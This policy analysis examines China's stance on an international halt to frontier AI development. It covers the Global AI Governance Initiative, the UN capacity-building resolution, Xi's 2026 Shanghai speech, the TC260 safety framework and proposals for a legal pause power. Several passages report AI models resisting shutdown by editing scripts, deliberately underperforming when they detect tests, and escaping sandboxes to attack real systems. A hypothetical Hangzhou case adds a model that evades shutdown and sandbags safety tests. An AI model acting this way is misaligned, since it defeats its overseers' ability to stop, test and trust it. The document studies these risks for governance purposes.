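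At the end of the paragraph, China opposes "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disruption of the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for foreign sanctions and export controls. The objection to exclusive groups could apply to a coalition that enforces a halt on states that never joined, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, which Beijing would help to run.

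China set no limit on capability or computing power in the text. The tiered management in the fifth proposal comes closest, but it doesn't bar developers from any tier. Chinese officials neither adopted nor rejected a pause, although the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter seven months earlier.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a summary issued on the day of the announcement, lists five core components, including the opposition to exclusive groups, but leaves out the sentences on equal rights and open source. The spokesperson may just have been abbreviating, but the selection suggests that officials cared more about obstruction by other governments than about an abstract right.

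The wording supports the narrower meaning of "equal". If every country had an unlimited right to develop AI, the word would add nothing. The eleventh proposal also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", which assumes there will be rules. The strongest support for the broader meaning is in the ninth proposal, which calls for consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". But China could still agree to a halt under a consensus requirement, so the proposal gives it a veto without committing it to use one.

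### What the United Nations agreed to

China brought part of this programme to the UN General Assembly the following year as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. "Capacity-building" means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

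The other governments accepted a weaker version of the principle. The resolution states that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI, while the Initiative uses the term "equal rights". A right implies that others must not obstruct its holder, whereas an opportunity may require only that AI be available to those who can pay for it. The phrase "equal opportunities" also appears in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out what states should do, and is followed by a clause on respecting intellectual property.

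China's other demands became milder too:

- On open source, the UN General Assembly noted both the benefits and "the potential risks".
- It encouraged technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse.
- It did not mention exclusive groups or monopolies, and called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.
- It left military AI out altogether.

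In his Shanghai speech two years later, Xi listed the resolution among China's achievements and stressed that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus. That consensus covers help for poor countries, but not the idea that one state may not withhold technology from another. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made this difference clear when he spoke about the vote. ABC News reported that he thanked the United States for its positive role but attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed in June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

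In the resolution, governments agreed to close the gap between rich and poor countries and to speed up innovation for the UN's development goals. A halt that kept poor countries from building ordinary AI systems would frustrate both aims, but a ban on systems that only a few companies could hope to build would barely affect either aim. The resolution therefore does not settle the question of a halt.

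### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi (2026) argued for shared development. He began by saying that steam, electricity and the internet had each brought "a giant leap" in development, and called AI a "rare, historic opportunity". He then asked countries to help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

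Xi's remark about injustice gives a reason for an equal right to develop AI, although the English text of his speech does not contain the phrase "equal right". Countries that industrialised late spent generations catching up, and Xi implied that the same could happen with AI. The argument applies to any arrangement that would keep today's leading countries ahead, whether it is meant to serve commercial interests or to protect people from harm.

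Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" at the end of a passage about risk, after calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems. He added that countries should jointly oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public, connects these words to American restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. This is the natural reading, since the US government defends those restrictions on national security grounds.

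The objection also applies to part of Amodei's plan, because he defends the American lead partly on national security grounds. It applies much less to a halt that protects everyone from the same danger, since no one's security would come before anyone else's. Xi gave no test for when a government stretches the concept of national security too far, and his own government uses a broad one. In its 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, China's cabinet wants to improve the use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security".

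He also promised that, over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and none of the pledges includes chips or computing power. The pledges would do much more to help other countries use AI than to help them develop advanced models of their own.

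Xi said he wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". He was describing China's domestic policy, and he plainly did not regard speed as the problem.

A month later the Foreign Ministry extended the principle to the choice of suppliers. Reporters asked about an American plan to warn countries that had signed a US statement on AI against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. Lin Jian replied that all countries have the right to decide "who they wish to partner with" and called for respect for their "digital sovereignty" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). China has a commercial interest in this right, because countries free to choose their models may choose Chinese ones.

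### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's economic policy gives it reasons of its own to defend the principle. The main programme is AI Plus, which China's State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) sets out. The cabinet released this document in August 2025 and instructed every ministry and province to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set these dates:

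- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) is to exceed 70%.
- By 2030, the rate is to exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is to be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

These figures are less exact than they look. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. The rate could refer to companies, households or devices, and a ministry could report success under almost any circumstances by choosing the most favourable measure.

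CGTN's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan highlights digital intelligence and human development* (2026) reported that the government unveiled the outline of the plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 13 March 2026. It is the first such plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists at Stanford. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, gives the main numbers.

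The planners want the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. They also want spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, which compounds to at least 40% over five years. Both targets are "anticipatory", a weaker category than the "binding" targets for grain or carbon emissions.

AI companies make up a small part of the economy. Xi said in Shanghai that the core industries of the smart economy were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. That would be roughly 0.7% of China's GDP, which is above 140 trillion in EUCLERA's translation, if the two figures are comparable. Beijing expects most of the gain to come from factories, hospitals and offices that use AI. Under a companion policy on manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research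 centre), officials plan to select 1,000 model enterprises and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts this focus on practical uses with the billions the United States is spending on pursuing superintelligence. If the contrast is right, China would lose less than the United States from a halt limited to frontier models. None of the official targets listed above requires a model that outperforms every human.

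The contrast is less clear than this, however, because the government also promises in the Five-Year Plan to study the construction of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Inspectors enforcing a computing cap would want to watch or close such facilities. In 2025, the State Council had already called for faster progress on the technology for them. The plan also encourages work on AI agents and swarm intelligence while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but it does not define general AI or give a date for it.

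Both programmes include the equal-rights principle. The State Council wants an international system for building AI skills based on "equal right, mutual trust, diversity, and win-win outcomes", and the planners repeat most of this wording. The planners also want China to hold "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology. A country can support equal rights and still try to lead, but a government that does both is asking for an open race, which advocates of a halt want to avoid.

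### The argument against a halt

None of these documents contains an argument against a halt as such, but an argument can be built from their claims:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. AI is so important to future prosperity that a country loses a great deal if it cannot develop it.
3. Countries are at very different levels today.
4. A halt would stop the countries that are behind from catching up.
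5. Therefore a halt would deny those countries their equal right.

The first premise is a political claim without legal force. China proposed it, and the General Assembly agreed only to "equal opportunities". But anyone who thinks governments should treat one another as equals will find it hard to reject outright. American officials might still say that a state loses some of its claim if it would use AI for conquest or repression. The Initiative rules out that answer by saying the right applies regardless of social system, but it doesn't argue for this.

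Chinese officials firmly hold the second premise. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the bluntest version, from Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI and said in December 2026 that "Development is paramount." The premise is less convincing if the halt covers only the most powerful new models. A hospital in Chengdu could keep using an existing system to read scans even if nobody trained a larger one. Beijing's own AI Plus programme is mostly about uses of this kind, which weakens the claim that a frontier halt would be ruinous. The loss would be larger over ten or twenty years, because the hospital would miss the better systems that developers would otherwise have built.

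Few people dispute the third premise. The General Assembly noted "with concern" that the divides between countries continue to widen.

The fourth premise is the argument's weakest, because some halts stop only the leading countries. Under the 2023 pause letter, for example, a Chinese company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could have continued until it reached that level. A country that was behind would have gained from such a pause if everyone had complied.

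The argument is persuasive more because of suspicion about motives than because of its logic. In *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and he described AI as a "core sovereignty capability". He was commenting on Amodei's plan, which includes export controls and, as Stan reported, US restrictions on China's remote access to data centres abroad. The Initiative clearly rules out such measures, but another plan for a slowdown could omit them.

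A defender of a halt can also reply that nobody has a right to endanger everyone else. Chinese officials could accept this and still ask that any limit on AI development apply equally to all countries and that all countries help set it.

### A freeze, a ceiling and a ban

The effects of a halt depend heavily on what kind of halt it is. In a hypothetical example with three countries, the leader has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower has used 10²⁵ and the latecomer 10²².

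A **freeze** would keep each country at its present level. The leader could keep training models with 10,000 times as much computation as the latecomer, only because it had started earlier. The principle rules this out on either meaning of "equal", and Xi's phrase "new historical injustice" describes it well. Even a temporary or sincerely motivated freeze would violate the principle, because each country would still have a different limit.

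A freeze would keep China behind the United States, but it would also preserve China's lead over nearly every developing country it speaks for. A government that cared only about its own position might find that somewhat attractive. But Beijing has told those countries that the gap must close, so it would find a freeze very hard to accept in public.

A common ceiling would give all three countries the same limit. At the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the leader and the follower would have to train smaller models than before, while the latecomer could increase its largest training run a hundredfold. This would satisfy "equal rules" and narrow the gap between the countries. Only the broader meaning of the principle, which includes a right to refuse every outside limit, rules out any ceiling.

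The details could still make the limit unequal. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so the leader would keep a system built with 100 times more computation than anyone could legally use again. The limit would then work like a freeze for the best models. Governments could avoid this by retiring every model above the limit, which would be expensive, or by sharing those models with all countries. Sharing fits the Initiative's call for open source, but it would make the most capable systems available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

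Scher and colleagues would set the same limit for every country but let Washington and Beijing write the first rules. To meet the terms of the Initiative, negotiators would have to open the drafting to other countries and drop or soften the sanctions on states that did not join. Dropping the sanctions would make cheating easier, so a fairer agreement might also be less effective.

A **ban on superintelligence** that left ordinary AI unrestricted would fit the principle best. No country has a superintelligent system, so none would have to give one up while a rival kept its own. Countries that are behind could still build everything the leader has already built. China could still meet its official AI Plus targets, and the Initiative's demand that AI stay under human control gives it a reason to support such a ban.

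Its weak point is the border between ordinary AI and superintelligence, because nobody can measure in advance which training run will cross it. Scher and colleagues draw the line so low that it would also restrict ordinary models. A higher line would restrict less ordinary AI but be more likely to miss the dangerous system. Chinese planners would have particular reason to worry about this border, since they want to explore "general AI" and have not said where it ends.

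Countries might also no longer be equal once the ban ended. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to build, the country with the most chips would have the best chance of building it first. The equal-rights principle gives Beijing grounds to demand a say in who declares the danger over and a share in whatever people build afterwards, but not to refuse a ban that applies to everyone.

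## Human control and the power to stop a system

For more than three years, Chinese officials have warned that people could lose control of AI, which is also a central worry behind Western calls for a halt. But Western advocates want developers to stop building certain systems, while Chinese officials want people to be able to stop a system after it is built. Neither China's Cybersecurity Law nor the government's policy on AI agents requires a company to end a training run because the model has become hard to control. One senior legal scholar has proposed giving the central government the power to order such a stop.

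### From a stop button to "loss of control"

At the Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke of a "stop button", by which he meant the ability to switch off an AI system. That would allow unlimited training as long as somebody could switch off the result. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for the ability to pause frontier development as a whole.

A developer has not met Zhang's condition if its model can resist being switched off. A strict government could conclude that nobody should train such a model until engineers know how to ensure that people can switch it off, which would be a conditional halt. Zhang did not make this argument himself, though his remark supports it.

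Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice-premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable danger that people neglect. He added that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Western advocates of a halt also criticize the AI race, because developers who fear losing it have less time for safety.

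Ding's remedy was different, however. He compared AI to driving on a highway, where you "can't step on the accelerator with confidence" unless the brakes work. In this comparison, brakes make it safe to go fast, much as Xi would later want his "fine steed" to run both fast and steadily. Ding also promised only to avoid "reckless" competition, a loose commitment because few governments would describe their own programme that way. Concordia AI still takes the speech as a sign of heightened concern, partly because top officials rarely call anything a gray rhino and concrete government action accompanied earlier uses of the label in finance.

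Xi took up loss of control in 2026. According to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, he raised it in January while discussing future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. On 8 July he warned the country's scientists of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone on AI had shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

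Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he used the two phrases that now recur in Chinese documents. In the bilingual text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) asked countries to ensure that AI "is always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he spoke specifically of losing control of AI.

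Xi's July sentence about loss of control ties the safeguards to the speed of the technology more clearly in Chinese than in English. Guo Jiakun's answer to Bloomberg on 15 September follows that sentence clause by clause. Guo therefore came closest to discussing pace when he was restating Xi's position, which a spokesperson could not easily have gone beyond.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of Xi's speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), keeps the phrase "always under human control" but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. The omission may mean little, because the ministry's staff cut much of Xi's closing passage, but foreign readers of the summary would miss the strongest warning in the speech.

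### What Beijing means by control

"Human control" can mean several things in Chinese policy. Arcesati notes that 可控, "controllable", has meant political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, depending on the document. She thinks 失控, "loss of control", is best understood as AI systems misbehaving, which is closer to the Western worry. But an essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before Xi's speech pointed to a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgment and power in general.

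How Chinese institutions test models also shows what they want to control. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that foreign testers emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A model that never criticised the Party but secretly copied itself to another server could do well on such compliance tests.

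Some officials also worry about other countries' models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in his September article that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A government can respond to this fear of a rival's AI by building its own models faster.

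### Three versions of the safety framework

The most detailed official treatment of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Guo cited in September. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes the framework. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024 to put the Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), published in an official science newspaper, called it a significant upgrade. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

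In version 1.0 of the framework, the committee described loss of control as something that might happen in the future, when AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take power from people. In version 2.0 it made preventing loss of control a general principle. By version 3.0 it was describing things that models had already done.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what they can foresee and control. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic gave the same reason in June for wanting the option of a pause.

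Under "behaviour that departs from expectations", the committee lists models that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by editing or disabling the shutdown script.
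- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of their isolated test environment to raise their scores, and then intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 names no companies, but the last case fits the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control, interrupt and reliably test a system. It is therefore acknowledging that Zhang's stop button, which was meant to interrupt a system, may not work.

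Some of the changes since version 2.0 reflect later events, namely the Hugging Face attack and Xi's Shanghai speech. TC260 copied a whole passage of the speech, including the words "always under human control", into its principle on preventing loss of control. It lists shutdown resistance with hallucination (confident false output) as an ordinary model defect. It puts the broader risk of AI escaping human control in a separate class of "derivative" risks, which it says may arise. This division is sensible, because a model that edits one script to avoid shutdown has not escaped human control altogether. But it also lets regulators treat early signs of such an escape as engineering faults.

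The TC260 committee repeats the formula of equal emphasis on development and security, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). It promises to study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which do not exist yet. It also lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk, in the same chapter as the risk that models will not shut down when instructed. Under that classification, a Western slowdown combined with chip controls would add to the dangers of AI.

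TC260 wants regulators to be tolerant of research, allow room for error and use "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies can try out new technology. It also calls for prompt measures against risks to national security and to human survival and development, but does not specify in these principles whether those measures include stopping a training run. Version 3.0 of the framework has separate guidance for model developers, so it covers training. But the framework is only guidance, so developers would still decide whether to stop training even if it clearly recommended doing so.

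### Binding law, guidance and proposals

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | On loss of control | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Revised October 2025 | Binding law | General risk monitoring only | Nothing new |
| Policy on AI agents from three government departments | May 2026 | Government policy, below a law | Names "operational loss of control" | Improper behaviour by an agent |
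| Mandatory national standard on agent safety | In drafting | Binding once in force | Not settled | Not settled |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Describes models that resist shutdown | Nothing by force |
| TC260 emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | No such scenario | A service in use |
| Safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies | December 2024 | Voluntary | Research on frontier safety | Nothing by force |
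| Zhou Hui's legal "safety valve" | Late 2025 | Scholar's proposal | Superintelligence as a threat to human survival | Development or deployment, temporarily |
| World Internet Conference expert report | November 2025 | Experts' proposal | Loss of control near superintelligence | Risky experiments and deployment |

China's Cybersecurity Law is the only law in force in this table, and it has the least to do with a halt. China revised it on 28 October 2025, for the first time since 2017, and added Article 20 on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article creates no new binding duties for developers and belongs to a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity. The article is addressed to the government, so a company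 could train a dangerous model without breaking it.

TC260's emergency-response guidelines are much more practical. They cover incidents involving harmful content, leaked or corrupted data, and cyberattacks. A company grades an incident on a four-level scale by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security would be at the top level, for example, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data one level below. The company then activates its response plan, contains the damage and notifies regulators of significant incidents.

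These guidelines cover emergencies in services that people already use, and containment can include suspending the service and retraining the model. They don't mention loss of control, although Concordia AI thinks the reporting channels and response teams could later be used for more dangerous incidents. The government's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is similarly general, adding AI safety to a list of risks to monitor that includes animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

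In a May 2026 policy, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard. They told developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over decisions. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind. A duty in that standard to suspend training when an agent evades its operators would give China a binding conditional halt, but the public description of the project gives no sign that the drafters will include one.

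### Proposals for a power to pause

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, he cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He also argues that China's AI rules are fragmented and that it is unclear who has authority over what. He wants a comprehensive AI law that covers systems from design and training to retirement.

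The word "development" matters because it would let the government stop a training run before anyone had used the model. But Zhou wants strict triggering conditions to prevent abuse, and he describes the valve as a further step after China has passed a comprehensive AI law. China is not close to passing one: the State Council announced plans for it in 2023, but in 2025 the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers do not all agree that the country needs such a law now.

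Zhou leads one of the two groups of scholars who have written model AI laws. In early 2026 both groups gave more attention to extreme risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou's colleagues at the academy asked developers to monitor for and take measures against catastrophes that might follow from a technical loss of control. The proposals Concordia AI describes involve early warning and emergency response but do not mention the power to suspend a system.

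An expert committee of the World Internet Conference proposed something similar for the whole world in November 2025. About 40 experts from China and abroad contributed to its report. They recommended international emergency protocols under the United Nations, which governments could activate on discovering a catastrophic risk. According to Concordia AI's summary, these would include "suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment". This amounts to a conditional halt, and it comes from a forum that China's internet regulator organises. But organising the forum does not amount to adopting the report, and official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

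CAICT gave a reason for not hurrying when it rated loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-like abilities) a "medium-low priority". The rating appeared in the report that also compared Chinese and foreign tests, where CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It thought loss of control would be very harmful but was unlikely in the near term, and it considered the technology immature. Leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they were already happening, although each did far less damage.

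Making a risk's priority depend on technical maturity is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors among ordinary hazards. It works less well for a danger that may arrive suddenly and be irreversible, because the risk gains priority only as the dangerous technology gets close. Advocates of a halt want rules in place before then. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

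The ranking also dates from November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, and no longer matches some of CAICT's own work. In February 2026, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. The categories it said it would test in the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, so Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for all of these risks and publish the results.

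### A model that resists its operators

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is training a model to work as an agent. Halfway through the run, its engineers discover that the model has edited the script they use to shut it down and has been deliberately doing badly on safety tests. No customer has used the model, and it has damaged nothing outside the company.

Chinese rules require little of the company at this point. According to Concordia AI, Chinese legal and industry experts, including Zhou, explained in *Science* in 2025 that the country's AI regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research. The Hangzhou company does not yet provide a service with this model. The emergency-response guidelines do not clearly apply either, since the incident involves no harmful content, data leak or outside attack. The behaviour matches the description in Framework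 3.0 almost exactly, but the framework is voluntary.

The agent policy fits best. It calls on the developer to detect the behaviour, intervene, block it and recover. The developer could do this by returning to an earlier saved version of the model, moving the shutdown script out of its reach and restarting the run the same afternoon. It would not have to find out why the model acted to avoid being shut down, or ask permission to continue.

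The company's duties would increase as the model came closer to the public. If the agent broke into another company's server, the incident would probably count as an ordinary cyberattack and be reported to the authorities. Before a public launch, the company would face the security assessments and outside testing that China's emerging system relies on, according to The Standard. This order makes sense if the harm comes from use, but it is less suitable for a model that can do harm from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The problem also affects Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British government testing sandbox.

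Under a conditional halt like the one in *Coordinated Pausing*, restarting the same afternoon would be a violation unless the company could show that the new version met the agreed safety thresholds. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training any model above the training limit, regardless of how it behaved, so the question of restarting one would not arise.

The conditional halt is weak here because it depends on tests, and this model was deliberately underperforming on them. If the engineers had missed that, the model would have stayed below the threshold and training would have continued. TC260 also says that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A halt that starts automatically on a failed test therefore needs another trigger, such as evidence of deception, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough.

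Zhou's safety valve would produce a third outcome, in which the State Council could order the company to stop, but the company would have no duty to stop unless ordered, and officials would first have to learn about the incident. Officials might well be able to stop the run today by calling the company, since few Chinese companies would refuse the central government. Zhou's proposal would add explicit legal authority and limits on its use. This would also help foreign governments, which cannot rely on an informal power when they negotiate a mutual halt.

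### Why the rules are weaker than the warnings

Specialists explain the gap between the speeches and the rules in several ways. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argues that while Chinese companies lagged, officials saw the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she sees officials taking safety more seriously, partly because a country that wants to lead on global governance has to engage with other countries' concerns. She does not know whether this shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that for now China imposes "modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models that developers build applications on (DigiChina published her comments with Arcesati's).

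Lu's account implies that the rules should get stricter as Chinese models improve. Two developments since her comments in July partly support it, though neither limits training. The third framework is much more concrete about loss of control, and on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems.

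Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also expects stricter rules after Xi's speech, most likely more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may release. She thinks Beijing will keep open-source models despite the safety concerns because they bring it influence abroad. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a strict check beforehand could prevent some of the harm that a halt is meant to prevent. But because these rules would control deployment, they would not address a model that escapes during training.

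Arcesati is more doubtful about the motive, finding it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. Beijing reportedly might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, which she writes could reflect such a worry or simply a fear of leaking valuable technology. She suggests watching whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

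Tse thinks the two countries' experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, the official Chinese view is that AI is powerful but governable, and that the state can contain its risks through standards, regulation and oversight. A government that believes this has little reason to stop training, since it expects to manage the resulting systems. CAICT's ranking fits that belief, as does the list of priorities that TC260 published in April 2026, which includes agent safety and guardrails but does not name loss of control. The cases in Framework 3.0 are evidence against the belief, because they show models defeating the controls it depends on.

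## Chinese scientists and scholars on a halt

Some of China's best-known AI scientists fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, and a few have signed Western calls for a halt. Western advocates like to cite these scientists because several of them advise the government or represent China at international meetings. Their signatures show that a Chinese scientist with official connections can publicly support a halt. But the signatures are weak evidence of what the government would accept, because the scientists signed as individuals and other advisers put development first.

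### Who signed

According to MIRI, Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in English-language lists) signed the March 2023 letter. MIRI's memo also discusses Andrew Yao and Xue Lan but doesn't identify either as a signatory, although a signature from either would have been relevant.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists Yao, next to Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. He may be Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, but the newsletter does not name his company and the name is common. The newsletter names only about twenty famous signatories, so Xue and Zeng, whom it does not mention, could still be among the 71,390 signatures that the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* now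 shows.

| Scientist | Posts | Pause letter, March 2023 | Prohibition, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner; dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI | No documented signature | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | No documented signature | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; outside adviser to the State Council | No documented signature | No documented signature |
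| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; member of a national committee on AI governance | Signed | No documented signature |

Yao, Xue and Zeng also help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Unlike those institutes, CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude that its main function is to represent China abroad. They find its leaders' claim to government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear.

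Zhang and Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Western lists of Chinese support for a halt sometimes include the statement, but it does not call for one, so a person could sign it and still oppose every kind of halt.

Yao has warned about AI as bluntly as Western campaigners have. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted by Singer and colleagues). Xi had sent him a public letter praising his scientific work that same year, so Yao was in high favour and evidently felt free to say this at an official event.

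### "Better slow than sorry"

Zeng argued for a slowdown in February 2026, four months before Anthropic proposed the option of a pause. He was speaking to Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts in English under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", and the editors mentioned the October 2025 statement in their introduction.

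Zeng distinguishes artificial general intelligence, which he calls a tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, which he expects to be more like a living thing. A superintelligence would have its own consciousness, and people might not be able to understand or control it. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic because it would be so capable. Zeng thinks the current method of giving models values, which trains them on people's ratings of their answers, would probably fail. He would like a superintelligence to develop empathy and altruism by itself, though he doesn't explain how engineers could achieve this. He concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit" until safety has a solid foundation.

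The part about consciousness is speculative, but the argument does not depend on it. The models that edited their shutdown scripts, described in TC260's framework, were hard to control whether or not they were conscious.

In the excerpts, Zeng asks for less than the October 2025 statement does. He does not call for a prohibition or say how much developers should slow down, who would check, or whether China should slow down first. He says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, a duty that would apply to China as well as the United States. He also recommends the Global AI Governance Initiative to the world, although it contains no limit on development. He separates useful AI from superintelligence, so his position does not challenge the AI Plus programme.

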